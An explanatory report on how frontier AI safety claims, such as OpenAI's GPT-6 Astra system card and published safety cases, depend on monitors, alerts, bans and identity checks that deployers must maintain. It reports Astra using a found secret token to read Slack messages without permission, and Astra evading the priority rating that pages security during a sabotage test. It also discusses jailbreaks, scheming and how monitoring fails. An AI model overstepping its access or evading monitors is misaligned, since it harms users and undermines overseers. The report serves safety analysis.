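# How frontier AI safety claims depend on controls that deployers are assumed to maintain

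## Developers, deployers and the documents that claim a model is safe

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes an account of the model's risks and argues that the safeguards around the model make it safe enough to use.

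Many people use an AI model only through a product that a company other than the model's developer built, such as a bank's help desk, a programming tool or a hospital's note-taking software. That company decides who can log in, what the model can access and who reads the alerts. If the developer's safety argument assumes that someone does these jobs properly, the argument depends partly on a company that did not write it.

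The developer is the company that trains a model and publishes safety claims about it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines developers similarly, including only organisations that design and train complete systems and excluding firms that build products on top of them. Those firms are deployers. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from OpenAI, defines deployers as organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. The term also fits an organisation that uses a model only in its own work, such as a law firm with an in-house research agent. The end user is the person who uses a deployer's product. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with GPT-6 Astra, which it trains, released in September 2026 and deploys in ChatGPT.

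### One request, from the end user to the model and back

Suppose a small business owner uses accounting software with a built-in assistant that runs on Astra. She asks the assistant to find the unpaid invoices and email a reminder to each customer.

The accounting company, as deployer, knows more about the user than anyone else in the chain. It holds her name, payment details and history with the product. She sees a text box and may not know which model it uses.

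The company's software then composes the model's input. It adds standing instructions (the system prompt), some invoice records, and a list of tools the model may call to her sentence. The company can change all of this at any time. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for deployers, includes sample instructions that make Astra stop less often to ask for approval, and an end user would normally never see such text. The software can also attach a safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user. OpenAI advises deployers to hash the username or email address (scramble it into a code) so that no identifying information leaves the deployer. It recommends these identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them.

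The request travels to OpenAI through the API, the interface between a deployer's software and the model, and sometimes passes through another company first. Vercel, a web-hosting firm, runs a gateway between deployers and several developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a deployer can send the end user's identifier through the gateway.

OpenAI can read the text, knows which customer account sent it, and has the identifier if there is one. It cannot tell whether the person typing is the business owner or someone who has stolen her password, but it can screen the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier, a small model that sorts text by topic, which checks whether the content touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. Flagged content goes to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers that violate OpenAI's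 policy. OpenAI can also hold back the reply while it runs further checks, stop the request, or block an individual user.

To send the emails, Astra returns a structured instruction naming the deployer's email tool, and the accounting company's application runs the tool. So the deployer decides whether the reminders go out at once or wait for the owner to click, and whether the same tool could also delete her mailbox. OpenAI sees the instruction and whatever result the application reports back. The model's text then goes to the deployer, which can filter, edit or log it before the owner reads it.

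OpenAI can notice a pattern of abuse that spans many customers, which no single deployer could see, while the deployer knows who the user is and what the model's actions affect.

### Four access routes

The accounting software uses Astra through OpenAI's API. A model can reach its users in three other ways, and each divides the work differently.

| Access route | Who runs the model | Who can run safeguards | What the developer knows of the end user |
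|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The developer | Account and usage |
| The developer's API | The developer | The developer around the model, the deployer inside its product | The customer's account, plus an identifier if the customer sends one |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company or the developer, by arrangement | Developer, cloud company and deployer, by arrangement | Whatever the cloud company passes on |
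| Downloadable weights | Whoever downloads them | Whoever downloads them | Usually nothing |

OpenAI announced Astra for ChatGPT, its own API, and the clouds of Microsoft (Azure) and Amazon (AWS Bedrock). A fourth way to distribute a model is to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever receives the weights also gets the refusal training, which a capable user can often undo with further training, but not the classifiers that run on the developer's servers.

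Monitoring coverage can vary even within a single route. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a misalignment monitor for customers' use of the model, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond what the user asked. OpenAI runs the monitor in ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and the Responses API, but not in the Chat Completions API, another interface to the model, because OpenAI says Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Some Responses API requests have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can still raise alerts for these requests, but it cannot link them into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

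The consequences of an alarm also differ by interface. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, while a task running through the API stops. A deployer's choice of interface therefore changes which safeguards apply, though an engineer might make that choice for convenience. OpenAI's description of the monitor's coverage names neither Azure nor Bedrock, so it is unclear whether requests made through those platforms get the same treatment.

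### System cards and safety cases

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects the company's cards for each model, along with addenda for later versions. The cards change after publication. OpenAI published the card for Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times that month, once to correct health-test scores that a misconfigured evaluation had distorted.

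A deployer deciding whether to build on a model can read its public system card. OpenAI presents the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which also contains details that could help attackers. The internal report informed the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, and then the leadership's decision to launch. Withholding such details is reasonable, but it leaves deployers with a shorter document than the one that informed the launch decision.

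A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). For a frontier model, those conditions include who can access it and how. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator.

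A safety case differs from a system card mainly because the developer has to explain why its test results are enough to conclude that the model is safe. In a system card, the developer can report the results and leave readers to draw the conclusion. The explanation in a safety case may still be poor. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some critics think they create false assurance.

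Safety cases are still an immature method for frontier AI. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK's AI Security Institute, says that nobody yet knows how to produce a full and correct safety case, and that for now their main use is in companies' internal decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star". An outsider who wants to know why a developer considers a model safe will therefore usually start with the system card, and has to reconstruct much of the argument from it.

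### Testing the model and testing the system

Safeguards are the measures a developer applies to reduce harm. They include refusal training, which changes the model itself, and classifiers, monitors and account bans, which operate outside it. A developer can test the model with only its training, or the whole system with the external safeguards switched on. A reader of a system card needs to know which test produced a given number.

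OpenAI ran several of Astra's main safety tests on the bare model. One set measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks and 97.3% of the high-risk biology ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% and 5.8%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. Bare-model results are still useful to a deployer because they do not depend on a classifier that may not run on the deployer's access route.

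Other tests covered the system, including its safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a configuration of Astra with safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so Astra was stricter but also blocked more legitimate requests. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks through a special testing API, with feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new techniques for getting help with developing exploits, and then added mitigations for them.

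A model's configuration can matter more than the model itself. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue access programme gives vetted security defenders more permissive settings. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit without Daybreak Blue, and 92% with it. A proof-of-concept exploit is a working demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw. A reader who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge what Astra will do for customers with the other configuration.

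A system-level result applies to a deployer's product only to the extent that the product runs under the tested configuration. These tests cover the developer's system and do not include the accounting company's instructions, the reach of its email tool or the staff who are supposed to answer its alerts.

### Capability thresholds

The safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do. Developers set these requirements in safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that apply to every frontier model they build. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could create a kind of threat with no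 ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not yet rule out a Critical rating and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of any model rated Critical for cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported later in August that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged that Astra's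 safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

Anthropic's current policy works differently. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, still lists capability thresholds, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, it gives Anthropic's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The plan for the weapons threshold includes classifiers, controls on which trusted users get exemptions from them, and continual testing for jailbreaks.

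At both companies, the case for releasing a highly capable model depends on a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI runs most of Astra's safeguards on its own servers. But it can trace abuse to an individual end user only if the customer sends a safety identifier, and its misalignment alerts reach the customer's security team only if the customer has set up a channel to receive them. This raises the question of whether a developer's safety claim covers safeguards that customers maintain as well as its own, and who checks them.

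## How a safety argument comes to depend on a deployer

A developer's claim that a model is safe rests on many smaller claims, and a deployer's choices can make some of them false. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete safety argument for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper considers only safeguards that a developer applies to its own assistant's API, so no deployer appears in the argument. Adding a deployer between the assistant and its users shows which claims would come to depend on that deployer.

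### The argument without a deployer

Clymer and colleagues number their claims. The top claim, C0, is that the assistant with its safeguards does not raise risk above a threshold, which the developer might set as an expected number of deaths per year. Three claims support it:

- C1: The assistant can push risk past the threshold only by helping novices along one known pathway to harm. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.
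- C2: Risk along that pathway stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
- C3: The safeguards do stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the evidence supports C2. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests that experts have written. It records how many requests each person fulfils and how long that takes. These figures go into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that would exist without it. The model calculates risk as

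R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Uplift is R with the assistant minus R without it.

Safeguards reduce R by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use five answers a day. With an assistant that has no safeguards, he would finish in 20 days. If evading safeguards adds 60 days, he needs 80, and fewer novices will keep going that long. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can set them to err towards overstating the risk.

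Testing continues after release, and claim C2.1 is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. Such a jailbreak makes an assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. They do not settle whether a month is fast enough for harms that an attacker could cause within days.

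### Where the deployer enters

Further down, claim C2.2.1.3 links the red team's results to the real world. Under this claim, the tested safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning that real attackers will find the deployed safeguards at least as hard to beat. In the example, the two versions differ only in how often they learn to block newly discovered jailbreaks. The deployed system does so every 24 hours, while the test system does so every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day, so the faster updates do not make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

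The developer can make this comparison because it runs both versions. When a deployer runs the product, the developer can't see part of the deployed system. Suppose the test setup included an identity check at sign-up and a person who reads alerts, but the company behind the accounting assistant has neither. The tested system then had stronger safeguards than the deployed one, so C2.2.1.3 is false for that product, even though the model and the developer's classifiers are identical.

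A developer can make its safety claim less dependent on deployers by giving no credit for anything they do. It would test only the safeguards on its own servers, in the most permissive configuration that any deployer can select. This would raise the risk estimate, which might force the developer to block more legitimate requests. The tests could still miss some risks, because a deployer's product can also make attacks easier. If the product splits each job into small tasks and sends them to the model separately, a classifier may never receive enough of a harmful request to detect it.

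The same problem affects the claim that the model behaves in the test as it will in deployment (C2.2.1.5). Part of the evidence is that conditions change little between the two. That is plausible for a developer's own assistant, but a deployer can give the model instructions, company records and tools that the red team never had.

Clymer and colleagues treat account bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells red-team members when it would have banned them, but lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their scores. To work out how much time to add, it has a second red team try to get past its identity checks, often called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The paper's example is login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. The developer needs to run this second test only once for each set of checks.

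When a developer sells a model through an API, each deployer sets its own identity checks. A banned user might need weeks to get back in at a bank that verifies passports, but only a minute at a product that accepts any email address. A single conservative estimate of how long a ban keeps a user out would therefore have to be based on the deployer with the weakest checks. The developer may also be unable to ban an individual end user without the deployer's help.

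C3, the claim that safeguards stay in place, depends on the developer's commitments and on a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. That judgement is reasonable for classifiers on the developer's servers, but not for controls that a deployer runs. The deployer can remove those controls and often has a business reason to, for example because a filter annoys paying customers or an approval step slows an agent down. An engineer may also drop a control by accident while rewriting the product. C3 therefore needs evidence about deployers when it covers assumed controls, and the example contains none.

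The one-month deadline depends less on deployers, because Clymer and colleagues allow the developer to restrict access in an extreme case, and a developer that serves the model itself can do that without the customer's agreement. If the fix has to come from customers, the month must cover noticing the problem, telling them and waiting for them to change their products.

### What a few weak deployers do to the total

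In the safety case, the red team has at least the resources of a real novice, including any jailbreak posted online. But a real novice can also choose which company's product to attack, so results from a red team that attacks a single system may overstate how long an attacker needs.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much this could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose a certain amount of attempted misuse produces 1 unit of risk when it passes through deployers that run some control, and 50 units when it passes through deployers that do not. If 2% of traffic goes through deployers without the control, and misuse is spread in the same way as other traffic, the average risk is

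0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 0.98 + 1.00 = 1.98

So the risk is about double what the developer would calculate if it assumed that everyone ran the control. Now suppose that attackers look for the weak deployers, and 60% of misuse attempts end up there:

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 50 = 0.4 + 30 = 30.4

The share of deployers with the control has not changed, but the risk is about 15 times higher than in the first calculation. In general, if a share s of attempts reaches the weak deployers, the risk is 1 + 49s. The risk would cross a threshold of 5 units once about 8% of attempts went to those deployers. A developer can therefore infer little about risk from the fact that 98% of traffic is covered unless it also knows where the attempts go.

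Most safety arguments rely on more than one control. If an argument relies on five, and each is independently present at 95% of deployers, about 23% of deployers lack at least one (1 − 0.95⁵).

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had to multiply confidence levels in the same way when they tried to quantify confidence in a whole argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, they applied Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for building and checking safety cases, to a small piece of a cyber misuse case with seven components. To be 95% confident in all seven together, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each, which they thought would be extremely hard to achieve.

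Barrett, Fox and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. For five controls with a 5% doubt about each, the total is 25%, so at least 75% of deployers have all five in place. They list independence as an assumption of this method too, but the 75% minimum holds however the controls are related.

Controls are unlikely to be independent in practice. A company with no security staff will probably lack several at once. Correlation changes the picture as follows, with each control still present at 95% of deployers:

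| How missing controls are spread | Deployers with all five | Deployers with none |
|---|---|---|
| No deployer lacks more than one | 75% | 0% |
| Independently | 77% | About 3 in 10 million |
| The same deployers lack all five | 95% | 5% |

Correlation helps if each control covers a different risk and the argument needs all five, because more deployers then have the full set. But if the controls are meant to back each other up, correlation can ruin the argument. A developer that assumed independence would expect almost every deployer to have at least one control, but one in twenty might have none, and attackers could seek those deployers out.

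In safety engineering, a common cause failure occurs when one event, such as a flood, disables several protections together. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests using related ideas to judge the strength of AI guardrails. Among deployers, the common cause could be a popular software template that has every protection switched off by default.

### A safety case with no outside customer

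Google DeepMind has published a safety case for one of its own models, and outside reviewers have examined it in detail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's general approach. To guard against misuse, DeepMind plans to write a detailed argument that its safeguards are enough, identify the key assumptions and try to break them. Its red team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in more effort than the team does. Shah and colleagues say red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

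The published case is an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It is meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals. According to the case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

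DeepMind set the required level of stealth by comparing the model with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The argument about what the model cannot do therefore depends on oversight by the deployer, which in this case is also the developer.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. Then they checked its logic, weighed the evidence, listed ways the model could cause severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow.

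The reviewers found that DeepMind had not supplied a system model, which is a description of the parts that make up the system whose safety is in question. Without one, they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They drew up their own system model with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other ten components matter because they can make up for what the language model lacks. A model that fails to discover facts about its surroundings in a test may find them in its instructions or stored memory once deployed.

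DeepMind also did not define the environment. It wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products that billions of people use. The reviewers could not find out which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who would oversee it. They concluded that DeepMind had assumed effective oversight without giving evidence for it. They suggested, among other remedies, limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms, and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever those mechanisms are missing. A developer could attach the same condition to a control that it expects customers to run.

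DeepMind drew a stronger conclusion from the test results than they supported. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Barrett and colleagues thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

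The reviewers also praised the case for its clear top claim and thoughtful evaluations, commended DeepMind for releasing the tests, and found the argument unusually explicit for a public justification for releasing a frontier model. DeepMind had already listed many of the doubts the reviewers raised, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. A DeepMind researcher clarified the top claim before the review began, and the company could comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply.

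Some of the criticism is open to challenge. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard for a deployment decision. One of their examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight is also weak. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a faulty software update in 2012, less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Their other main example, the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024, passes that threshold.

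The findings about the missing system model and the undefined environment still hold despite these objections. DeepMind could have described its own workplace in its published case but did not. A developer that sells a model to thousands of companies would find such a description much harder to write.

### What safety engineers criticise

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In industries such as aviation, engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. They base it on hazard analysis, working out what could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm would be, and how to reduce it. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept any remaining risk.

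According to Feakins and colleagues, AI safety cases are mostly attempts to justify releasing a model that already exists. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. But they credit the AI work with rigorous evaluation methods and a valuable way of thinking about deployment risks.

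This criticism applies only in part to the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, because its red team keeps working after release and the developer must act on the results. But the case starts from a finished model and does not specify who is responsible for a risk that arises inside a customer's product. If a developer relies on customers to check identities, someone has to decide how much risk to accept from those that do it badly. The developer may believe the customer has accepted that risk when the customer has never heard of it.

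Engineers have long worked with parts whose makers do not control how others use them. McDermid and colleagues call work on a general-purpose model "upstream" safety and work on a product in its setting "downstream" safety. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force around frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

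The car industry's ISO 26262 standard allows a supplier to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues say this is difficult in practice, and give the example of an electric motor that one of them worked on. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, put one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more complex than analysing one actual design. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer cannot analyse them all. The developer can instead limit the permitted uses, or state the conditions a use must meet for the safety claim to apply.

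Assurance 2.0 has no obvious place for such conditions, because its standard categories of remaining doubt concern the argument and its evidence. As a preliminary idea, Barrett, Fox and colleagues proposed adding "contextual doubt" for environmental uncertainties that strongly affect safety but are outside the developer's control. Doubt about whether a customer reads its alerts would fit this description well.

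### Does safety belong to the model?

If safety depends this much on the setting, it may be a mistake to call a model safe at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question without specifying where and how people will use the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself can look like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Better refusal training would not help, because the attacker does not need a jailbreak. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be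 outside the model, such as the scanners that email providers already run.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents or bias. They also accept that models should refuse to produce outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They see an advantage in developers keeping control of access, because a company that can review hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model judging a single request.

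Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model, while others belong in the wider system or the setting where people use it. He objected to blanket statements that rule out either. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and aligning models is useful.

O'Keefe's side is strongest where a property holds in every setting. If a model cannot help with a dangerous task in any realistic setting, no deployer has to prevent it from helping. This is why developers like inability arguments, and why it matters that the DeepMind case turned out to rely on oversight. Refusal training is a weaker example because, although it stays with the model across deployments, it works only when the model can recognise from the conversation that a request is harmful.

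As models improve, developers can also no longer rely on inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues assume that tests have already ruled one out, and OpenAI is in a similar position with Astra's cyber abilities. A working exploit helps a security team fix its own software and helps a criminal break into someone else's, and both may ask for it in the same words. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, the safety of providing an exploit therefore depends on who receives it. If a vetted customer gives other people access, the customer may be the only one who knows who they are.

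## Monitoring, alerts and bans that need the customer's cooperation

OpenAI checks how GPT-6 Astra is used from its own servers. It runs the misalignment monitor to catch agents that overstep their instructions, and it restricts or bans users who appear to be misusing the model. OpenAI can do only part of each job itself, because the customer runs the agent's tools and knows who the users are.

### What the misalignment monitor covers

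OpenAI says in the overview of the Astra system card that it has added the monitor to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment, meaning whenever Astra uses tools for people outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page from launch day, makes the same claim without mentioning any limits by interface. Those limits appear in a later section of the card and in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers' engineers that divides API requests into three groups.

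| API request | Monitored | OpenAI can stop the conversation automatically | Alerts from this monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes | If the customer sets them up |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No | If the customer sets them up |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | None |

OpenAI can link a new request to an earlier conversation and block it when the customer uses any of three features. Persisted reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning available for the next request, a WebSocket keeps a connection open between messages, and compaction condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. An engineer who decides how a product stores its conversation history therefore also decides whether OpenAI can halt a misbehaving agent, and turning on alerts does not enable automatic stopping.

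OpenAI says it leaves out Chat Completions because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. This may reconcile the limits with the overview. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. If Astra always reasons, then no tool-using inference happens in Chat Completions, and the overview's "all" is accurate. But OpenAI does not make this argument, and a reader would have to assemble it from distant parts of a very long document. The overview also leaves out the alerts-only group. OpenAI does monitor those requests, but a reader could easily assume that it can stop them too.

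OpenAI's documents are not quite consistent. The card names persisted reasoning and WebSockets as the features that make stopping possible, and the guide adds compaction. OpenAI's Help Center article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists all three as conditions for monitoring and does not mention alerts-only requests. An engineer who read only that article would conclude that OpenAI does not monitor alerts-only requests, although the card and the guide both say it does.

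Monitoring also seems to depend on which model the customer chooses. Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Since OpenAI introduced the external monitor with Astra, a customer that moves an agent from Astra to Sol to save money apparently loses the monitor. Sol is less capable at cyberattacks than Astra (OpenAI rates its capability as High rather than Critical), but an agent running on it could still delete the wrong files.

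OpenAI set out these arrangements for GPT-6 Astra in September. On 17 November it published a separate document for GPT-6.2 Astra, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has its own safeguards section.

### Why a stop can come too late

The monitor runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the monitor checks what it has done. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

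Suppose the owner in the accounting example asks for reminders about unpaid invoices, and Astra starts emailing every customer, including those who have paid. The accounting company's software sends some of the emails before the monitor flags the conversation. OpenAI can refuse to generate more, but it cannot recall the sent emails or clear those already waiting in the company's queue. To use invented numbers, if the agent sent one email every four seconds and the monitor took 20 seconds to react, about five would go out first. OpenAI gives no typical delay in the card's monitoring section or in the guide, so a customer cannot easily work out how much damage to plan for.

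Some of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse can act sooner. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on patterns inside the model while it generates text. If they flag likely harmful content, OpenAI pauses the reply, runs another check, and blocks the reply if that check confirms the problem. Holding every tool call for a similar check would slow agents down, which may be why OpenAI runs the misalignment monitor alongside them, although it does not give a reason. OpenAI also tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

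OpenAI says the external monitoring system parallels the one it uses internally, but the response to alerts is different. Inside OpenAI, the monitor pages people who can stop a workload, and the most urgent alerts go to the security team. For customers, OpenAI describes automatic stops and optional alerts, but no equivalent team on call. A customer that wants to investigate what an agent did inside its systems has to provide someone to do it.

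### What the customer has to do

A customer's software first has to detect that OpenAI has stopped a conversation. If the block comes before the reply begins, the API returns HTTP 403, the standard web code for a refused request, with the error code `misalignment_policy_violation`. If the reply is already arriving piece by piece, the error can appear partway through. Software often repeats failed requests automatically, but OpenAI tells customers not to do this with a blocked workflow. An engineer could also mistake the error's general type, `invalid_request_error`, for a formatting problem, so OpenAI advises customers to check for the specific error code.

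The application then has to stop carrying out actions for that conversation. The customer should save the request and response IDs, the tool calls and its own records, and show whatever is available to the person responsible for the task. That person compares the agent's actions with the intended work and reviews any changes already made. In the invoice example, someone would have to find out who received an email by mistake and decide whether to apologise.

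OpenAI puts this more gently in its Help Center, where it says customers "may want to consider" a way for a person to review the agent's actions. The difference in tone matters because false alarms are possible. OpenAI stresses that a flag does not show that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. The API has no general way to resume a stopped task, so a customer whose agent did nothing wrong still loses the rest of the task and may be tempted to treat the whole system as a nuisance.

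The customer has to set up alerts separately. OpenAI sends them through a webhook, an automatic message to a web address that the customer operates. Each API project, a subdivision of the customer's account, needs its own webhook. Alerts about a ChatGPT or Codex workspace need another, which only a workspace owner can set up. If an engineer adds a project and forgets to configure its webhook, the customer will get no alerts about that project.

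The message contains only an alert ID. The customer's system checks that the message came from OpenAI, then uses a key with the right permission to fetch the details, including the IDs needed to find the affected work. One field, `request_paused`, shows whether OpenAI registered a block. OpenAI warns that the agent's work may not have stopped even when a block was registered, so the customer has to check its own task records.

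With alerts-only requests, only the customer can stop the agent. If nobody has set up a webhook, the monitor may flag a serious problem without the customer hearing about it, and the agent carries on. OpenAI still learns how frontier models misbehave, which it considers the monitor's main value. That may help it improve later models, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent is already causing harm, such as deleting files.

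One of OpenAI's tests gives a rough idea of the workload. OpenAI had Astra redo the final turn of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and, without asking for permission, used it to read Slack messages as that service.

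At that rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 such turns a day would have to investigate about six serious flags daily. A company with 20 turns a day would get one roughly every 80 days, and staff may forget who is responsible for reading it. OpenAI cautions that the simulation does not directly measure the safety of external deployments, where tasks differ, so these figures indicate only the scale.

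A lack of alerts does not prove that a customer's agents behaved well, and OpenAI tells customers that alerts are not a complete audit history. The customer may have missed a project when setting up alerts, or may be using an interface that the monitor does not cover. The monitor can also miss misbehavior. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that contains less evidence of what it is doing. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly in a copy of some internal systems, Astra sometimes avoided the priority rating that would have paged the security team. A more sensitive monitor, designed for the test and able to see all of Astra's reasoning and actions, caught almost every attempt. Because OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide, these results give little indication of how often the monitor misses ordinary overreach.

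### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not store a customer's requests and responses. The monitor still runs on these customers' traffic, but the explanation of what it found may be missing.

An ordinary alert gives a category as the reason, which OpenAI notes is not a transcript or a full investigation report. Under zero data retention, the reason can be blank. The customer then knows which request raised a concern but may not know whether the agent deleted something, looked at private data or sent it somewhere. OpenAI says in its Help Center that it cannot give a detailed explanation of a chat it has ended under zero data retention, and that the user cannot resume the chat. It recommends reviewing the work the agent has already done.

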